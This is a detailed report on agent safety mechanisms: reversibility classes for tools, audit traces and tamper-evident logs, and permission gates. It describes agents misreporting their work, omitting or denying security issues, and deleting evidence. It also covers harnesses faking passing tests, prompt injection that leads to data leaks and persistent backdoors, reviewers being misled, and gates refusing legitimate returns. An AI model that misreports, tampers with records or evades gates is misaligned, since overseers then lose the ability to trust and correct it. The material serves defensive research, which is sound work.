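Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach outside services. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4.

These are shares of tools, not of calls. Agents read far more often than they send or delete, and Anthropic has estimated that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are reversible or change nothing, and conclude that if an agent makes n calls, it should expect at least (1 − ratio) × n to have costs it cannot avoid if the user's wishes change. The number could be lower if the agent rarely uses the tools that carry those costs.

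The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, again with AI assistance, and gave 148 ratings. An AI system had proposed 139 of these ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to reverse, and six were lower. The review wasn't an independent check, because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved an AI system's suggestions, and the paper doesn't present it as one. The match rate therefore doesn't measure the labels' accuracy or prove that the classes are unworkable.

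Agreement also varied widely between classes. Sufi agreed with 28 of 34 labels in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but with only one of 31 in R1, moving 15 of those tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. If each class counted in proportion to its size in the registry, the overall match rate would be about 74%. The suggested policy lets an agent make R1 changes first and tell someone afterwards. In this reviewer's judgment, at least, almost nothing belongs in that class without extra arrangements such as a confirmed saved copy.

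MCP has its own, simpler way of describing tools. The Model Context Protocol's schema lets whoever builds a server attach four hints to each tool:

| Hint | What "true" means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy things rather than only add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
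| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities | True |

None of these indicates whether anyone can undo the call. Sending an email only adds something, so its `destructiveHint` should be `false`, even though nobody can take the email back. Overwriting a file is destructive, but a version history may make the file easy to restore.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes to see how much information was lost. Read-only tools became R0. Among the others, tools that reach outside entities became R4, while the rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 got a different class from the registry's draft label. The hints gave a higher class than the label for 85 of these and a lower class for 33. No combination of hints produces R2, so the 118 include all 13 tools labeled R2 in the comparison. More seriously, ten tools that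 the registry puts in R4 were marked read-only by their hints, which made them R0. If the registry is right about those ten, a harness that relied on the hints would let an agent do something irreversible without asking. The registry's labels are drafts, however, so some of the errors may be in the labels.

The hints also depend on trust, because whoever runs a server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore tells developers to treat hints from untrusted servers as informational and to use sandboxes or network controls where they need a guarantee. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the July revision lists no change to the four hints. An interest group is now considering, among other things, whether hints should be able to change between calls, according to the Model Context Protocol page on its work. A hint about reversibility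 would need to change between calls to be useful, because the same deletion can be undone while a copy exists but not after the copy expires.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether their classes would help a gate decide which calls need permission. They took 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted the calls for which different rules would have required permission. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in what the agent read. The attacker succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of those. A simple rule that requires permission before every write would have paused 18 of the 29 calls. Their own gate, which becomes stricter about sending data out once the agent has read any, would have paused all 29. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their gate would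 have required permission 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule.

All 11 extra catches come from one decision, to treat fetching a web page as a possible way of leaking data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted it as ordinary reading, their gate caught 18, the same as the simple rule. The gate also didn't reduce interruptions, which is one of the main reasons to grade actions. Adding saved copies removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because few of the recorded calls were edits to private files. The replay also couldn't show what would have happened next, because nobody answered the requests and so the agents had no answers to react to.

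### Actions that close off other states

Several years before tool-using agents became common, researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for results, worked on the related problem of side effects. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way because its designers didn't think to penalize that. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty for side effects in general, based on how many states the agent's actions make unreachable.

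Reachability, written R(x; y), measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability with which the agent can eventually get there, so it is 1 if the agent can be certain of arriving and 0 if it can't get there at all. Another version multiplies by a discount for every step needed. With a discount of 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

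The obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the state the agent has produced and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would exist if it had done nothing. The trouble is that this takes its maximum value of 1 for any irreversible action, however small. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states x:

penalty = (1/number of states) × the sum over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

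Take an archive that holds two months of logs. A cleanup tool can delete the older month or both, and there are no copies. The archive has three possible states, with these reachabilities:

| From | To both months | To newer month only | To empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newer month only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the baseline because both months remain if the agent does nothing. Deleting the older month makes one state unreachable, for a penalty of (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. Deleting everything makes two states unreachable, for a penalty of (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases. If the agent can restore the older month from a copy, deleting only that month leaves all three states reachable, and the penalty falls to zero.

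The difference can change what the agent does. Suppose it earns 3 points for the space freed by deleting one month and 5 for deleting both, and each penalty is multiplied by 7. With relative reachability, the agent nets 3 − 7/3, or about 0.67, for one month and 5 − 14/3, or about 0.33, for both, so it deletes only one. With the simpler measure, both options have the same penalty, so no multiplier makes deleting one month the best option. An agent using that measure has no reason to limit irreversible damage if it has to do some.

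Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner from which it could never be moved. Even the push to the side was technically irreversible, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. The simpler measure treated both pushes as equally bad, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the side. As with the empty SQLite table, requiring exact restoration can hide the difference between a trivial leftover and a serious loss.

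An agent's behaviour also depends on the baseline with which the current state is compared. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant removed a dish from the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it, because eating is irreversible. When they used what would have happened if the agent had never acted, another agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

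The method needs a list of all possible states and a simulator to predict what would happen without the agent. Nobody has either for a company's email and databases. Unless someone supplies weights, the method also counts every state equally, so a lost holiday photo can count as much as a lost payroll record. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later moved from counting states to rewarding the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, which is closer to what people care about (*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, 2020).

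Other work builds the undo step into training. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), an agent returns to the previous state whenever an action turns out much worse than expected. In a simple game about walking along a cliff, this reduced the number of falls by more than 99.8%. But the game software can always restore the previous state, which may not be possible outside a game.

### Scoring reversibility by degree

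*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of an undo sequence to tool-using agents. Before an agent makes a call that would change something, POLAR searches for a series of further calls that would reverse the change, and it blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. It draws on the current state of the database and on a set of rules, written by hand for each field of business, that lists how each tool's effects can be undone.

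Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. If another tool reverses the call exactly, the score is w, the rule writer's confidence in that rule. If the call can be undone only under some condition, the score is w when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an undo leaves a loss, such as a fee, the score is w × (1 − loss). Calls that use up something irreplaceable or affect the outside world score 0.

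For a series of calls, POLAR works backwards from the last one, since people usually have to undo actions in reverse order. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose an airline's agent is about to change a passenger's baggage and then the flight. Undoing the baggage change might score 0.99. If rebooking the old flight means paying a fare difference, with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.05, that step scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the sequence also scores 0.855 and passes. If the sequence also includes emailing the passenger a certificate, that step scores 0 and so does the whole sequence.

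Taking the minimum makes sense for steps that nobody can undo, because one such step prevents full recovery. It works less well for losses that add up, because ten changes with a moderate fee each score the same as one. POLAR adds up losses only to choose among sequences that have already passed. It also never runs the undo sequence or simulates the state after the call, so a passing score shows only that the rules contain a route back.

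The cutoff makes a big difference. In one set of logged decisions on airline tasks, POLAR found a route scoring at least 0.80 in 36.6% of cases and a route scoring at least 0.50 in every case. A graded score gives more information than a label, but someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with six models as agents. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones scored lower. On retail tasks, five of the six models scored lower.

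Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. For one model, Kang and colleagues switched off every kind of rule except exact inverses. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent that makes many mistaken changes may score higher simply because POLAR blocks its changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit beyond blanket refusal, and that task scores don't measure prevented harm.

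### Reversibility and severity

Another problem, the retail results suggest, is that POLAR refuses calls that nobody needs protecting from. The calls it refused most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are what many customers contact a retailer for. These calls score 0 because they affect the outside world, even when the customer has asked for them.

The harm a mistake does depends on more than whether someone can undo it. The total harm is roughly h × T + L, where h is the harm per hour while the wrong state lasts, T is the number of hours until someone restores the correct state, and L is the loss that remains afterwards. Exact restoration brings L close to zero, but it does not change h, and T may be long.

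Suppose an agent switches off a hospital's appointment system and an administrator switches it back on six hours later with every record intact. The system's state is restored, but patients have missed treatment in the meantime. If an agent mistakenly sends a supplier a second "thank you, received", nobody can unsend it, but h and L are both practically zero. The PocketOS deletion resembles the hospital outage, since the data came back but nobody could undo the disruption on Saturday morning.

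Waghmare and Sufi's classes partly reflect how severe an action is, although they aren't meant to replace a judgment of severity. R3 includes every change to availability, even one the agent could reverse in a second, so the hospital outage would require permission. The duplicate thank-you is in R4 and would require permission too.

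## Recording what an agent did and why

Before the administrator can switch the hospital's appointment system back on, someone has to find out that an agent switched it off. The trace of the agent's run should make this quick to discover and show enough about why the agent did it for people to fix the cause.

### What a usable trace holds

A trace starts with the user's request and lists every tool call with its arguments and result. The arguments are easy to leave out. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard for agents sets seven minimum fields for audit records, which include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. After a leak, a record that the agent sent an email is little use without the recipient.

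The trace also needs to include the context, which is everything the model was given before it proposed the call. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the search results the same but varying the agent's saved notes about the user. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher made the agent 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite that publisher among its first three sources. A log of only the questions and searches would look the same with or without the note. Hagar's software therefore saves the complete context before each model call, along with the tool descriptions, the calls and any changes to files.

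For each call, investigators also need to know which credential the agent used, which rule allowed the call and who approved it. An approval is of little use unless it covers the exact action. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window. The firm's policy requires prior approval through a separate authorization server, and the approval must name both the recipient and the file. The server has no such approval, so the email broke the policy even though the user confirmed it.

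The last thing to record is the state before and after each change. Rollback requires the earlier state, and the later state shows what the call actually did.

Suppose a marketing employee asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers before Monday's mailing". On Tuesday a customer named Luis Ruiz can't log in. This is the (invented) trace:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from | The employee's request | Step 1 | Step 2 |
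| Context | The request and tool descriptions | The same, plus the result of step 1 | The same, plus the result of step 2 |
| Call | `find_duplicates(match="email")` | `get_customer(2210)` | `delete_customer(2210)` |
| Result | 1041 Ana Ruiz and 2210 Luis Ruiz have the same email address | Luis Ruiz, joined in May, no orders | Deleted |
| Authority | Marketing token | Marketing token | Marketing token; rule 7 allows ten deletions per task |
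| Approval | None needed | None needed | None needed under rule 7 |
| State | Unchanged | Unchanged | Before: full record, saved as copy 88. After: no customer 2210 |

The number 2210 in the deletion came from step 1, which searched for matching email addresses, and Ana and Luis share one. Neither result contained an instruction to delete anything, so this wasn't a prompt injection. The model had both names in its context and could have noticed the mistake. Rule 7 then allowed the deletion without anyone's approval. The company can restore Luis's record from copy 88, make the search compare names as well, and tighten rule 7. It can do all this without knowing why the model passed over the different names, which the trace doesn't explain.

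### Three places to record

The harness is the obvious place to record an agent's actions, because the request, the context and the proposed calls all pass through it. But it captures little of what a command does while running. If an agent runs a script called `cleanup.sh`, the harness can log the call and any output it returns, but not the files the script deletes.

The service that carries out an action can log it no matter which program sent the request. In the PocketOS case, Railway could record `volumeDelete`, the token and the time, but it had no information showing that the user had asked for something else. A service also can't distinguish a person from an agent using the same account. In another part of Zhao's example, the mail gateway lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. A person may have sent the fourth, the agent may have sent it by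 an unlogged route, or the log may have lost an entry.

An operating system can record every process, file change and network connection on the agent's machine, including what `cleanup.sh` does. It can't record what happens on another company's servers or why the agent acted. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentSight* that in these records, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same as a compromised agent writing malicious code.

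AgentSight combines the first and third views. It reads traffic between the agent and the model on the agent's machine, where the traffic is unencrypted. It then links each model reply to system events by checking whether the agent started the process, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether the same file names or commands appear in both. In one test, a web page tricked an agent into sending out a system file that lists user accounts, and it reduced 521 events to 37 linked ones. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

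These links break when the effect comes later. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe an attacker who uses an agent to install an hourly job that gives the attacker remote control of the computer. By the time the job runs, the agent has exited, and the computer's own scheduler starts the job. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to any files, processes and connections that result. The scheduler picks up the label when it opens the job's file.

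This worked for the hourly job and for an instruction that one agent session left in a file for a later session to follow. AgentLoupe slowed the agent by at most 8%. But two cases are limited evidence, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels get lost or spread to unrelated events.

### AgentTrace and OpenTelemetry

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records an agent's activity from inside its software. The package wraps the agent's functions so that each call produces one entry when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. Operational entries cover these calls and their timing. Cognitive entries cover prompts, replies and any reasoning the model writes out, and contextual entries cover requests to websites, databases and files. Every entry carries a trace identifier, so a viewer can display a database query under the function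 call that led to it.

The paper calls the overhead minimal but reports no measurements. It also says that a failure to record never stops the agent. That makes sense for debugging, but it means an agent can delete something without leaving a record. For consequential actions, a harness could instead hold each call until the recorder confirms that it has saved the proposal.

AgentTrace can export its entries to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor ordinary software. The basic unit is a span, which records the start and end of one operation and links it to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool.

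These conventions are still unsettled, and OpenTelemetry lists their status as "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.39 added conventions for MCP.

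Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, software built on version 1.36 or earlier should also not switch versions by default. Two products that support OpenTelemetry may therefore use different names for the same thing, so a search for one name will miss entries under the other. Even a settled format would standardize only the labels and would not make the entries complete or true.

### What agents report about their own work

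Many users never open a trace, because the agent finishes with a summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the summaries referred to about one action in eleven. A summary doesn't need to mention every file the agent opened, but the share was about the same in sessions that a person later had to correct, where more detail would have been useful.

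The claims that do make it into the summary are often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

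Much of the work behind such claims was real. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Another reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix. The service was healthy but still running the old version.

Agents also leave problems they have evidently noticed out of their reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes trials in which a planted file could take the place of a software module and run hidden code. The code ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of these, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. In some reports, they denied that the code had run, though independent logs showed that it had.

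The text a model writes while it works can therefore contain useful leads that the final report omits. But like the PocketOS agent's "confession", it doesn't prove what the agent did or why, because it may not match the calls that ran or the process that led to them. A log of tool calls is better evidence because ordinary software writes it as the calls happen.

### Keeping the recorder out of reach

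A log is better evidence only if the agent can't change it. An agent with a command line can usually edit any file its account can write to, and it may destroy evidence without meaning to. In some of the module trials, agents deleted or overwrote the file that would have shown the hidden code had run. A recorder should therefore run under a separate account, or better, on another machine, and accept new entries without allowing changes to old ones.

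The harness can be unreliable too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in each. One framework, SWE-agent, accepts a single tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for one call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records omitted calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument, but still looked complete.

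Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second recorder outside the harness. It logs all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the two records, treating entries missing from the harness's record as omissions and entries found only there as additions or changes.

Using rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It reported no invented or changed entries in 84 unaltered records, though it did find SWE-agent's missing calls.

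The second recorder needs to cover processes as well as model traffic. In another experiment, the researchers made a harness replace a failed test result with a passing one before either the model or the record received it. The model traffic contained the same false result, but the process log held the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

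### Logs that reveal tampering

Someone may also alter a log after the harness has written it. A recorder can make this detectable by calculating a hash of each entry. A hash is a short value that almost always changes if the entry does. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry.

Suppose a log holds three refunds. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, but this example uses one simple enough to work by hand. It multiplies the hash stored in the entry by 7, adds the refund in dollars, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The log stores the first three columns below, and anyone checking it calculates the fourth.

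| Entry | Refund | Hash carried from the entry before | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | $500 | 20 | 58 |
| 3 | $35 | 58 | 53 |

If someone changes the second refund to $50, the hash of entry 2 becomes 93, the remainder when 7 × 20 + 50 = 190 is divided by 97. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 58, so the check fails.

The forger can fix that by changing the 58 to 93, and the chain then passes. But this changes the hash of entry 3 from 53 to 7, the remainder of 7 × 93 + 35 = 686. Anyone who kept a copy of the 53 can detect the forgery. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, includes regular signatures or outside copies of the latest hash because an attacker could otherwise delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain.

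Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, build on such a chain. Each entry has eight parts:

- the call that the model proposed
- the rules that checked it
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- what changed
- the sources and environment behind the call
- the versions of the software
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

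After every 100 entries, the recorder hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Proving that an entry belongs to the batch requires only about seven other hashes instead of the other 99 entries. The recorder combines the final value with the one from the previous batch, so that a missing batch leaves a gap. It publishes only the result on a public blockchain, so the entries stay private.

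Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. These are the shares of attempts that each version of the system detected:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With batches | With batches and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two conflicting versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

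The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Two conflicting logs can each be internally consistent, so only a copy of the hash kept outside the log shows which came first.

The full system typically took 48 microseconds to record an entry, which is negligible beside most tool calls. Each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one entry per second, an attacker who takes over the machine could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of history that the recorder hasn't yet published.

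Most of the tests used artificial workloads, and the five real coding runs contained only 38 events in total. The detection rates follow almost directly from the design, so the overhead figures are more informative.

The researchers also compared ways of searching the log after a simulated attack. A search by field found the right rule check with no false matches, while a keyword search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. However, the researchers wrote both the scenario and the searches, and a plain log is a weak baseline.

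Few companies need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that publishing hashes makes sense when organizations in a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral record keeper.

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when the recorder wrote it, or whether every action got an entry. Dai and colleagues made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and all 28 passed the harness's own hash-chain check. The log from Zhao's agent also passes every check, although it records three emails and the gateway lists four. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their recorder is complete, and they say nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

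Zhao shows that a single unapproved email can disprove the claim that a person approves every external email, but that supporting the claim requires an independent record in which any unapproved email would have appeared.

### Volume, private data and missing links

Full traces are large, mainly because each model call repeats most of the previous context. If a run makes 300 model calls with an average of 400 kilobytes of context (invented figures), saving the full context of every call takes 120 megabytes. Storing each piece of text once and referring back to it takes far less space. Dai and colleagues kept an outside log that was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, mostly because two harnesses rewrote their entire file at every step. They estimate that 1.08 times would have been enough.

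Traces also collect private data. AgentTrace saves the headers of web requests, which often contain access tokens. The PocketOS agent found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task, and an agent could find one in a poorly protected log the same way. Masking tokens before saving a trace is an obvious precaution, but not everything private can be masked, because investigators may need to read a customer's message to understand what the agent did.

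One answer is to separate the content from the proof. *aiAuthZ* (2026) calculates its chain from hashes of the content, not from the encrypted content, so an operator can erase old messages and the chain still passes verification. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, so a company can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that destroying keys may or may not count as erasure under European privacy law, depending on the circumstances. In either system, once the content is gone, the log can still prove that a call happened but may no longer contain enough to explain it.

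Records can also break when one agent hands work to another. If the second agent's harness starts a new trace identifier, the records don't show that the second agent's instruction came from the first agent's request. Agent Flight Recorder stores the hash of the first agent's entry in the second agent's log. When the agents belong to different organizations, it also recommends a signed statement of what the second agent may do. This works only if both sides record the link.

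The model provider also keeps records, which the agent's operator can't alter. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside log exactly. But a provider receives individual calls, not whole sessions. A call usually includes the conversation so far, but an agent may shorten that conversation, pass work to other agents or use models from several companies. The result of the last tool call in a run never goes back to the model, so a provider could have an exact copy of the call that produced a deletion command but no record of whether the deletion happened.

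### Noticing what the record contains

Recording a mistake doesn't mean that anyone will notice it. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether someone had altered them. Models could usually explain what had gone wrong in the software that the agent was fixing, naming the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. They were much worse at spotting altered records:

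| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

If ten records in 1,000 were altered, Claude Sonnet 5's rates would produce about five correct alarms and 50 false ones.

A more structured check does better on a related task. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in an agent's report with the log of the run. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

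Both studies used finished runs, so neither measured how long a problem would go unnoticed while an agent was working. A better log could have helped Crane find the cause of the PocketOS deletion sooner, but it wouldn't have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds.

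## Checking an action before it runs

Nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion once it began, so preventing it would have required a gate that checked the agent's command before it reached Railway. A gate can be a list of fixed rules, a person, or a classifier (here, a language model that judges whether an action is safe and authorized). Many harnesses use all three.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule pairs a pattern with a decision. For example, a developer might deny any command starting with `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, and allow any command starting with `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. When the model proposes a call, the harness compares the tool's name and arguments with every pattern. If several match, the harness normally applies the strictest decision. If none match, it uses a default, such as asking the user. A rule can also depend on a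 file path, a web domain or the tool's reversibility class. The same call always gets the same decision, regardless of any text an attacker has planted.

But a rule matches how a command is written, which may reveal little about what it does. The rule against `rm -rf` doesn't stop a Python script that deletes the same folder. Users also often write broad rules allowing commands so that they won't be asked to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit inside OpenAI, where one configuration file permanently allowed a command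 that starts a second Codex session with its restrictions switched off.

Much of what people want to forbid can't be expressed as a permission pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain English with the controls built into the product. For example, "Never commit secrets" has no matching control, because permission patterns don't inspect file contents. An automated estimate found a match for 16.6% of the written rules, but that figure is too high, because people who checked a sample of the matches confirmed only about 35% of them.

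One alternative is to write rules about consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", which only postpones the decision until the agent proposes a call.

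### Human approval

When a rule requires approval, the harness holds the call, shows the user the command and waits. The harness runs the call if the user approves it. If the user refuses, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the call's result, and the model can propose something else. The user may know something that isn't recorded anywhere, such as that a colleague still needs the files an agent is about to delete, but this helps only if the user reads the prompt.

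Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to object. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users may reject a plan that is safe but a poor way to build the software.

Users pay less attention as approval prompts accumulate, which engineers call approval fatigue. It also undermines other controls. Trębacz and colleagues observe that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write overly broad rules, and the harness then stops prompting them about dangerous calls too.

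Yan compared three kinds of gate in an experiment with 113 people. Each participant supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject every action, one relied on a model to review actions, and one used the rules about consequences. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but gave the weakest protection. Yan's counts imply that the group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for the group that reviewed every action and 54% for the group that relied on the model. Participants in the group with rules had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that got through.

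### A classifier that judges each call

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. Anthropic made it the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. A proposed call goes through these steps:

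1. The harness applies the user's rules and a built-in list of tools that can't change anything. It ignores "allow" rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. If the call edits a file inside the project folder, the harness allows it without consulting the classifier, on the theory that the user can review and undo such edits through version control.
3. For other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, the classifier gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
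4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final answer.
5. If the final answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness hands control back to the user.

In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The command can change state and isn't a file edit, so under auto mode it would reach the classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier to block it because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

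The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or anything else the agent wrote. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad call and keeps planted instructions away from the classifier. However, if an agent proposes cancelling job 4417, the classifier can't tell whether an earlier search showed that the job belongs to the user.

With OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, Codex runs most commands inside its sandbox without review. When the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox, a second agent approves or denies the request in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. In a sample of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After these denials, the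 agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of cases where an agent overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving bad commands, and that it never reviews what happens inside the sandbox.

### Anthropic's comparison of people and the classifier

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

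Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The results are striking, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own data at stake. A developer who might lose a month of work would have more reason to read the prompt. The comparison also includes only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the lack of stakes, because the testers had no data at stake at the start either.

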